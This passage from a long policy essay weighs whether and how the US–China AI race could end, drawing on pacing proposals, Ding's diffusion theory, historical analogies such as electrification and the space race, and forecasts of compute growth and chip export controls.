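In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would slow recursive self-improvement by barring a company from using a significantly better model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after finishing it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

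Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It may be a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it does very little to slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an AI Futures Project forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the next model can benefit from six more weeks of ideas.

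The waiting periods would do more, because they would interrupt the feedback from one model to the next. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the takeoff, the project expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

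Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain in September. If six more generations of Claude come before a dangerous system, as Häggström (2026) assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, delaying each by 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop rather than slow down a little.

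The disagreement is partly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks careful development can make the risks very small, and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland expects that aligning superintelligence will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China would allow, and therefore thinks an international deal is probably necessary.

They also disagree about what China would do if America stopped first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, leaving negotiators little time. Amodei wants to keep the lead through export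 controls while pacing development. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

### Whether a freeze would end the race

Slowing development fails both tests for ending the race, because rivals can still catch up and they keep trying. A freeze that everyone obeyed would pass the second test, because nobody would be trying to build better AI. But it would last only as long as the agreement did, and it could leave the competitors closer together than before.

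Under a common limit, the leader would have to stop while followers could keep improving until they reached the limit. A six-month lead would disappear within the first year or so. Companies could also keep buying chips to run existing models, so more compute would be available for training when the limit was lifted. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, there would be 32 times as many after five years. Any secret or permitted research would also make each chip more useful.

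The countries would then restart level with each other, with much more compute. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that are nearly level are the most likely to end up in Preemption. Solving alignment would create a further problem, because it would remove the main reason to hold back without making victory less valuable. If the chance of a catastrophe fell to zero in the simplified calculation above, cheating on a pause would be advantageous for any value of C.

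Scher and colleagues propose a globally monitored project for building more capable AI. If no one could build it anywhere else, no country could restart the race when a freeze on development ended. Without something like this project, the freeze would have to be permanent to keep the race from resuming.

A temporary freeze could still make a later race less dangerous. Countries would have years to learn how to inspect each other, and they could agree to share the benefits of AI, which would lower W. The naval powers started another battleship race after more than a decade without one, but a freeze on AI would also give researchers time to work on alignment, a safety benefit nobody expected from the naval treaty.

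Some people want one power to gain enough of an advantage in the race to stop everyone else, then pause for as long as it needs to make superintelligence safe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, uses the term "pivotal act" for a step that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous system. Under this plan, foreign inspectors would not need to trust each other, because one country would do all the inspecting. The winner would also have more time than a country with a short lead.

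If one country won dominance and then paused AI development, the pause would come after the most dangerous part, the bid for dominance. The race would already be over, so the pause would only make the next stage safer. The winner could abandon the pause at any time, because no other country would be strong enough to stop it.

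## The competition goes on without an end

Dominance, a stable balance or a treaty would end the AI race by changing what rivals can do or want, but none of these has to happen. The United States, China and their companies could go on competing for decades, with leads that grow and shrink but never become decisive. This outcome meets neither test for an end, since rivals could still catch up and would still be trying to. People who expect it think countries will benefit from AI as they did from electricity and computers, by using it well rather than by having it first.

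### Ding's diffusion theory

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed case for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in most of the economy and make other inventions more valuable. Ding argues that a country's power depends much more on how widely it adopts such a technology than on who invents it.

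The rival explanation is leading-sector theory, in which a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the two explanations fit history. Britain did well in the first Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanical and civil engineers who spread machinery and the factory system. In the second, Germany had the top scientists and a dominant chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through many more of its industries.

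Japan is the most useful case because it contradicts leading-sector theory. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, so the theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. But Japan's total output peaked at 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s. Computers had spread faster through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom.

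Ding explains such differences mainly by skill infrastructure, the education and training that give a country many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Nineteenth-century Britain had mechanics' institutes with evening lectures, and late twentieth-century America had computer science degrees. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. He thinks American policy focuses too much on stopping inventions from leaking to China. Turning away Chinese students would be self-defeating, because they add to the number of AI engineers in America.

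### Why slow adoption shrinks a lead

Under this theory the competition runs in a cycle. A developer releases a better model, customers start using it, rivals produce something similar within months, and a newer model replaces them all. Any lasting advantage belongs to the customers and comes from retraining staff, reorganising work and putting data in order, because rivals take longer to copy these changes than to copy a model.

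Suppose one country gets a new kind of AI six months before its rival and spreads it through its economy at a steady pace over 20 years. The rival also spreads it at a steady pace but needs only 15 years. The rival catches up two years after the first country starts, when the AI has reached 10 percent of each economy, and finishes while the first country is still below 80 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on adoption being slow. If the early starter needed two years and its rival a year and a half, the rival would not catch up until both had finished. By then, the early starter might have used its advantage.

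### Electrification

Electricity spread slowly. Thomas Edison's companies opened public power stations in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The share reached about 78 percent in 1929.

Early adopters of electric power gained little because they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The motor still turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from it to each machine. The larger gains came when managers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in light single-storey buildings, and switch one off without stopping the others. Productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s, several times faster than in the previous two decades.

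Most of the benefit of electricity went to its users. Edison lost control of his electrical business in 1892, when his financial backers merged it with a competitor to form General Electric. General Electric, Westinghouse and Siemens became very large companies, but the factories, shops and households that bought cheap power gained far more. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001.

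Countries fared similarly. Britain had an early lead in electricity, but American factories electrified faster. The British scientist Michael Faraday discovered the principle behind the generator in 1831, and Edison's company opened a power station in London a few months before it opened one in New York. But at the end of the First World War, London alone had about 70 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies, and Parliament did not create the body that built the national grid until 1926.

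The United States was already ahead of Britain in manufacturing per person by 1913, when steam still drove most factory machinery, so electricity does not explain how it took the lead. Ding attributes that lead to the earlier spread of machine tools. Electricity is better evidence that inventing a technology does not bring lasting control over it, and that users can take a generation to learn what it is good for.

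### Doubts about the theory

Daniel Drezner, an international relations scholar, objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as a technology's vocabulary appearing in many kinds of patent. The objection matters little for AI, which already has uses in most industries.

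The delay is a bigger problem. If a general-purpose technology takes decades to produce its benefits, power begins to shift long before anyone can see it. Governments then have little reason to act, and almost any economic statistic from the early years fits the theory.

David Kang offers a simpler explanation of Japan's failure. Japan had about half of America's population, so it could never have matched America's total output. China has four times as many people as America and needs only a quarter of American output per person to do so. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's economy, at about 65 percent of America's, is still smaller relative to America's than Japan's was at its peak. This shows that China has not caught up, but Kang is right that China has more room to grow than Japan had.

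### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI will remain a technology people use, and they reject the tendency to treat it as a separate species. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

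Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use the product. Faster invention doesn't remove the delays that come later. For example, a hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to test it, train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. In another essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they write that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, someone could build AGI and the race would carry on much as before.

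The quality of any one model is therefore weak evidence about the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood their view. By the same logic, an impressive model would not refute that view.

Their view fits what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, in which AI does much of the work people do now, faster and more cheaply. Independent states survive, labour and capital still matter, and no country gets a weapon that defeats all the others. Supporters disagree about almost everything else, including how soon AI will advance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expected AGI to take "years, if not decades". Altman and Amodei expect dramatic progress much sooner, but they have also written essays in which AI automates most jobs without overturning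 the political order.

The cautious version of the doctrine is easier to defend. Davidson argues that one country could outgrow the rest once automation is nearly total. Anyone who expects that level of automation to leave the balance of power unchanged has to explain why that growth would not happen, or why it would spread to everyone.

### Two countries in different contests

Several essays from 2026 argue that the United States and China are running different races. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon. The Trump administration cares about who develops superintelligence first, while Beijing has encouraged schools to teach the use of AI, pressed employers to slow job losses and written formal rules for AI that it offers to trading partners as a model. Chang Che's *There Is No A.I. "Race"*,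 a New Yorker essay from September, argues that the first to innovate rarely wins.

In a working paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, the business scholars Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen describe how China treats AI as an input to production, like energy or steel, that can improve factories, robots and logistics. Rithmire argues in an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School that American talk of a race has obscured the contest over AI adoption.

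This can be true even if Ding is right that the United States is better at diffusion, because a government can make adoption its priority while its country remains worse at it than one with more software engineers and more companies used to buying software. Chinese firms are also still pursuing frontier AI. Amadori and colleagues cite a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is now the company's main objective. Both countries are in the sprint and the marathon, but they differ in emphasis.

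Talk of a race can also keep a race going. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares reactions to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025 and trained on Nvidia chips that met American export limits. American officials saw a leak in the controls and a reason to tighten them, while Chinese state media saw proof that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself. R1 had needed far less compute than people assumed such a model would, yet neither government lost interest in building more computing capacity. Liu and Widder conclude that claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as evidence of the race. Such a competition can continue without a finish line, though the American lead in models is real however people describe it.

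### The space race

The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI, after the Soviet satellite of 1957. The race that followed Sputnik is the standard example of a race with a finish line, but that line was set only after the race had begun. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, and by that measure it had won. The next month President Kennedy set a different goal, a Moon landing before the end of the decade. His advisers thought the United States had a good chance of landing first, because neither country yet had a big enough rocket.

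In July 1969, Apollo 11 met the goal of landing people on the Moon, but the effort was already shrinking. NASA's share of federal spending had peaked at about 4.4 percent in 1966 and fell to about 1 percent by 1975. The agency cancelled its last three planned landings in 1970, and nobody walked on the Moon again after December 1972. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed in all four test flights. The Soviet Union abandoned it in 1974 and concentrated on space stations.

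The wider rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union continued after the 1969 Moon landing. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 11,000 warheads that year to roughly 40,000 in 1986, and the Cold War ended only when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Even the race to the Moon has restarted with a new competitor, China, which plans to land people there by 2030.

Apollo may have helped the United States more through the technology it spread than through the landing. In 1963 the programme bought about 60 percent of the integrated circuits that American companies made, which helped a new industry grow and cut its prices. Soviet engineers built excellent rockets, but Soviet industry was much slower to adopt computers.

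A country that builds superintelligence might gain more than the United States did by landing on the Moon. The landing brought the United States prestige but didn't enable it to stop the Soviet Union from doing anything, whereas better AI could help a country with hacking, weapons and building the next generation of AI. The space race shows that a country can reach a named goal without settling the rivalry, but it doesn't show that losing is always as harmless as it was then.

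### What AI has changed so far

AI has not yet transformed the American economy. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. The construction boom is set to be one of the largest in peacetime American history, but most of the money pays for imports. The stock market boom brings the total gain to about 0.6 percent.

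Both figures measure the effect of investing in AI rather than of using it. The effect of use should show up as higher productivity, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". Ding's theory predicts such weak signs for a technology in its early years, and so does the view that AI will matter little until it can do its own research and enormously after that. The figures are evidence only against the idea that today's AI has already given the United States a decisive economic advantage.

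Software companies adopted AI earlier than most. Narayanan writes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many of them, but they release software moderately faster, they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. A year earlier, people had expected this much AI coding to bring an explosion of software and make engineers obsolete.

American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is clearer evidence that advances cross borders. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this use, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies, which include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, chose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that customers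 can keep control of their data.

Under Ding's theory, this is good for the United States, because American firms become more productive with technology that Chinese firms paid to develop. The committee chairs see a security risk and warn that replacing the Chinese models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models. Both assessments could be right, because an American company can profit from a Chinese model and come to depend on it. But it is hard to shut a country out of the competition when it can download its rival's work, or when its rival's companies want its products.

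### The phase-change objection

Every general-purpose technology in Ding's history needed people to improve it, but AI that does research might not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI and global risk quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks it is plausible that AI development will reach a "phase change" after which the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. Wei and Solingen, two of Ding's reviewers, ask whether AI's ability to replicate itself makes it unlike earlier technologies.

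The objection is strong because it describes a case without the delays that the rest of the argument depends on. Hospitals, factories and armies adopt new tools slowly, but an AI laboratory that uses its own model for research has to reorganise only itself, and it has the money, skills and motive to do so quickly. A lead could then grow inside one company while other organisations were still retraining their staff. Countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that using AI will matter as much as inventing it. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that they may never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs enormous amounts of compute.

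Ding replies partly that the predicted arrival of AGI keeps moving back. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Ding recalls hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away, and says, "It's always two years away from being two years away." Past forecasts of this kind are a reason for caution, but if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, the process has already begun, and those forecasts are weak evidence about it.

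Salvaggio (2026) is suspicious of that evidence in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic commissioned METR's report, and the redacted version came out about two weeks before a share sale that aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. On the other side, oliviahelens suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Possible motives like these are a good reason to want open data, but they don't show how fast AI is improving.

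Narayanan gives the most substantial reply, prompted by an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI does. He argues that handing tasks to AI doesn't necessarily automate the whole process, and that automating a process doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Individual scientists have grown more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if every researcher consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Narayanan expects people to remain essential even if AI systems overcome their current weaknesses as researchers, which might happen soon. In his view, AI will take over any task that someone can specify, and people will do the hard-to-define work in between.

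If research still needed people, that would limit how much AI could speed it up, but the limit could be high. If people had to do a tenth of the work at today's pace and AI did the rest instantly, research would still go ten times faster, which could be enough for the leader to pull ahead faster than rivals can copy its work.

Narayanan also concedes that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could break the balance that keeps people in control, and considers it a better target for regulation than compute. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) lists preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement among the policies that both camps support. Whether AI remains a normal technology therefore depends partly on whether companies keep people in the process. If they do, the competition is more likely to stay a long contest over adoption, but a company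 that expects to win by removing people has a reason to remove them.

### What would count against this view

Weak productivity growth cannot refute a theory that predicts decades of delay, and an announcement of AGI would not refute the view that AGI is not a milestone, but other observations could refute these positions.

The clearest evidence against endless competition would be a lag that kept growing. Open-weight models have stayed roughly six months behind the best closed ones. If the lag rose to a year and then to two years over several generations of models, while followers still had access to chips and to the leaders' products, followers would no longer be keeping up by copying. Anthropic made a prediction of this kind in an early presentation to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote. It said the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for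 anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In late 2026 the leading American companies are still close together, but the models of 2027 and 2028 will be a fairer test of the prediction.

Narayanan's human bottleneck argument could also be wrong. It implies that the speed-up in AI research should level off as companies automate the last tasks they can specify. It would be strong evidence against the argument if a laboratory's progress kept accelerating after people had stopped choosing the experiments and checking the results, especially if its compute had not grown to match.

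A third kind of evidence would be a large effect without wide adoption. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If a government disabled a rival's military networks using a model nobody else had, that would answer his question, even if hardly anyone in its own economy used the model yet.

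## Whether computing power that arrives late still matters

If the competition lasts for decades, most of the compute that will shape it does not exist yet, but if something settles the race in the next few years, chips that come online afterwards may change nothing. The question matters most for China, which has far less compute than the United States but is trying to make its own chips.

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) calculates that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old supply about 70 percent of the total, and today's chips would supply less than 3 percent of it in three years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that sales have grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year, but even at that rate today's chips would supply only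 about 6 percent. Within a few years, who gets the new chips will matter much more than how today's chips are divided between countries.

The United States acquired 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 percent over the whole period since 2022, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch AI's figures. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of its compute, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

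Parrack (2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from Forethought. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Neither figure is exact, because smuggled and rented chips are hard to count.

### How long it takes to add compute

In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how long each way of adding compute takes. The last column of the table applies those times to a project that starts in December 2026.

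| Step | Spending on compute | Time needed | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months | mid-2027 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | late 2028 |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | late 2030 to late 2031 |

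Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. If OpenAI's compute kept growing at its 2025 pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

Long lead times delay only projects that have not started. A factory that a company began in 2023 will probably deliver chips in 2027 or 2028, whatever anyone decides now. Investors have not pulled back yet, either. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, about 2 percent of American GDP.

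They also estimate how long a large data centre takes from approval to running chips: 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians that exclude finding and preparing the land, and the Emirati figure does not account for the war in Iran. Individual projects can go much faster. OpenAI had the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, and xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

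Companies will pay a lot to avoid being late. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a mid-sized American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A region can still fall behind, as Europe has. In June 2025 the European Commission had 76 expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories", and a year later nobody had started building one.

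AI could shorten some of these times. Much of the planning, design and permit work is office work, and builders can start on permits before they have the money. But American chip factories built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct. If AI instantly did everything that comes before construction, a new factory would still take two and a half to three years instead of four to five. ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Each silicon wafer then takes months to go through the factory, and engineers find many causes of defects only by running wafers and examining the failures.

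AI could help sooner in existing factories, where better analysis of defects means more working chips from the same number of wafers. Robots might eventually speed up construction too, but building the robots first would take time.

### When China could make its own chips

China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, so its factories produce weaker chips and discard more of them. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis of company plans that projects the Chinese company Huawei will make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow between those years. If Nvidia's grew 2.5-fold, for example, Huawei's would grow by a quarter.

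Huawei's data centres are also small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that the company's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China will make AI chips in significant numbers in the early 2030s if American enforcement of export controls stays mediocre. The date could slip to the late 2030s if the United States enforces the controls strictly and extends them to chipmaking equipment and components. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar date and says that Chinese planners expect to need ten years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because Scott Alexander, who writes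 Astral Codex Ten, also helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*.

China could make chips in large quantities and still not catch up. If the American stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year, China's would have to grow 3.9-fold a year to close a nine-to-one gap in five years, or 3.1-fold in ten. China could close the gap in that time only if its factories expanded much faster than Taiwan's, or if American growth slowed.

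For now China depends heavily on American chip designs. A Fortune commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. It also cites research from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China gets a quarter of its compute through remote access. Chinese companies rent much of this remote compute from data centres in Southeast Asia.

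### The case that late compute comes too late

If AI research takes off within two years, only chips that already exist or that factories are about to deliver would matter. Nothing a government starts building now would be ready in time, apart from a few data centres. A Chinese chip industry that matures in 2033 would be irrelevant, and so would American subsidies for new factories.

The AI Futures Project forecasts that the crucial period of the AI race will be 2027 and 2028, with China three to six months behind throughout. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and expected little change by 2027.

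Any one American laboratory has a smaller advantage, because the country's chips are divided among several companies. In the project's scenario, China puts two thirds of its compute into a single national effort, which then has 10 percent of the world's total, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. The United States has a fivefold advantage over China in that scenario, but its leading company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese effort. Newer figures are better for the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, about two and a half times as much as all of China, although Google's customers use some of it.

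The project also doubts that China could make up for its lack of chips with more researchers. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because chips limit the experiments. It concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make almost no difference. That seems to understate the effect, since a fourfold advantage would make progress about 1.9 times as fast if the returns to talent diminished at a steady rate. The better reason to discount this advantage is that it would disappear once AI did the research, because the number of AI researchers depends on compute.

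The AI Futures Project concedes that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff did not come until the 2030s. If AI instead adds only a few points to economic growth each year, countries will gain more by using it well than by making the chips, as Ding's theory predicts. In the hardest cases, the takeoff comes between about 2029 and 2035, and decisions made today about chip factories could affect who has compute when it starts.

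#### Anthropic's closing window

Anthropic argues in a May paper that the next two years are unusually important, because compute strengthens the feedback that widens a lead. If the United States blocks smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation, Anthropic thinks it could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In the paper's other scenario, the United States leaves the loopholes open and China stays nearly level.

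The paper also says that there is no finish line, which is hard to reconcile with locking in a lead. A two-year lead would be a great advantage in 2028, but unless it kept growing, Chinese developers would have those 2028 capabilities in 2030. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict. Its case for urgency is strongest if AI is about to do most AI research, which its own data suggest may be happening.

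### The case that compute keeps its value

Parrack reaches a different conclusion about speed and thinks that the United States can accept pacing while it continues to deploy AI. The American lead in models is only a few months, and a rival could erase it by stealing the weights. The lead in compute is worth years and is much harder to steal. If American compute has been growing 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, a ninth of today's total is what the United States had about two years ago.

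Compute buys faster research, but with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally good. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so the estimate implies that

research speed ∝ √compute

Under this rule, doubling a laboratory's compute makes its research 1.4 times as fast, and nine times the compute makes it three times as fast. An American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

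The rule comes from one pair of numbers, so it is only a rough guide. If both laboratories have the same number of researchers, Greenblatt's formula for research speed gives a similar answer, 1.8 instead of 1.9. If AI does all the research, more compute also means more researchers, and the formula gives the full 3.5. By this formula, a compute advantage becomes more valuable as research becomes more automated.

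Compute also determines how many AI workers a country can run. If American and Chinese AI were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many, including several defenders for each Chinese AI attacker. Parrack calculates that the ratio would rise if China tried to win through research:

- China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9.
- China spends 0.5 on research and has 0.5 left to run AI workers.
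- An American laboratory matches China's 0.5 and leaves 8.5.
- 8.5 divided by 0.5 is 17.

This assumes that only one American laboratory matches China's spending. If three competing laboratories each spent 0.5, the ratio would be 15 to one. A large enough difference in quality could also outweigh the difference in quantity, since a hundred weak hackers may not find what one strong hacker can.

Late compute matters in this argument because AI workers are useful whenever they arrive. If China cut the American lead in computing power from ninefold to threefold in the 2030s, it would also cut the American advantage in AI workers to a third of its previous size, even if Chinese models were still behind.

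#### What a ninth of the compute can do

Better software lets a rival do more with few chips. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. A rival with a ninth of the leader's compute has to wait until the cost has fallen ninefold. At that rate it takes

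log 9 / log 13 ≈ 0.86 years

or about ten months. The rival could then run what the leader could run ten months earlier.

This assumes that the leader had as many chips ten months ago as it has now. If its compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, the rival would be only seven or eight months behind. Other limits make the estimate too favourable to the rival:

- The figure measures the cost of running models that can reach a known score. Training a new model is a different problem. If the compute needed for training falls threefold a year, the wait is two years.
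- The rival needs the better software too, by inventing, copying or buying it.
- The leader gets the same savings, so it still has nine times the compute.

A rival whose computing power arrives late gets the leader's old abilities and can use them only on a much smaller scale than the leader now can. That is enough to defend against last year's cyberattacks but may not stop this year's.

The calculation can also roughly check Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months. An 11-fold compute gap would produce a lag of about 11 months at 13-fold annual improvement and about 26 months at threefold improvement. Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if copying stops. With copying, Chinese models have stayed closer than the compute gap alone would suggest.

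### When the deciding point falls

If the AI race is decided in 2028, the chips that matter will come from factories that exist today. If it is decided in 2030, chips from upgraded factories would matter too, and after about 2032, so would chips from new factories, including some of China's.

Choosing a date after which new computing power no longer matters is hard, because AI can become decisive in research before it becomes decisive in the world. Suppose an American laboratory automates its research in 2028 but needs until 2032 to turn its lead into weapons that can disarm China. Chinese chips that arrive in 2031 could still help China hide its missiles, protect its networks or build better AI of its own. On the military route to dominance, the race is decided when the leader can stop its rivals, which might be years after it builds the best model.

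Governments and companies can also change when the intelligence explosion happens. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit on the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, and estimates that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay the explosion by about a year. An explosion delayed from 2028 to 2029 would still come before China expects to have many chips of its own, but one delayed by five years or more would not. The case that the United States has time to slow down therefore gets weaker as the slowdown gets longer.

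### Whether software alone can carry the acceleration

If software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration in AI progress, the leader does not have to wait for new data centres, and the race may be over before they are built. But if progress is limited by experiments, which need computing power, it depends on how quickly companies add chips.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the second view and links growth in AI's abilities directly to growth in compute. It assumes that research labour, human or AI, is never the constraint, which rules out a software-only takeoff. The paper notes that its model would stop being accurate if such a takeoff began. Under its assumption, the longer lead times in Epoch AI's table would slow AI progress and leave more time for late compute to matter.

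Chips could still matter after a software-only takeoff. If the leader's algorithms became a hundred times more efficient and a rival with a ninth of the compute then stole them, the rival could run a ninth as many AI workers as the leader, but about 11 times as many as the leader could have run before the takeoff. The rival's older chips would suddenly be worth much more, so the leader would need to protect its algorithms and weights even more carefully than its chip supply.

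The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. METR's assessment is a point for software, and Tadepalli's estimate is a point for hardware.

### Whether the leader can and will block rivals' chips

The United States has a great deal of control over who gets advanced chips, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of them, depends on equipment from America and its allies. A ban on selling finished chips affects a rival within months, since buying chips takes about half a year, but a ban on selling the machines that make them takes several years to have its full effect.

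The US government has been less consistent about using this power. According to the Fortune commentary, from October 2022 companies needed a licence to ship the best chips to China, and the government would refuse by default. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Regulators have since approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. If all of these chips arrived and each were about as powerful as an H100, they would increase China's compute by almost half from its level at the end of 2025.

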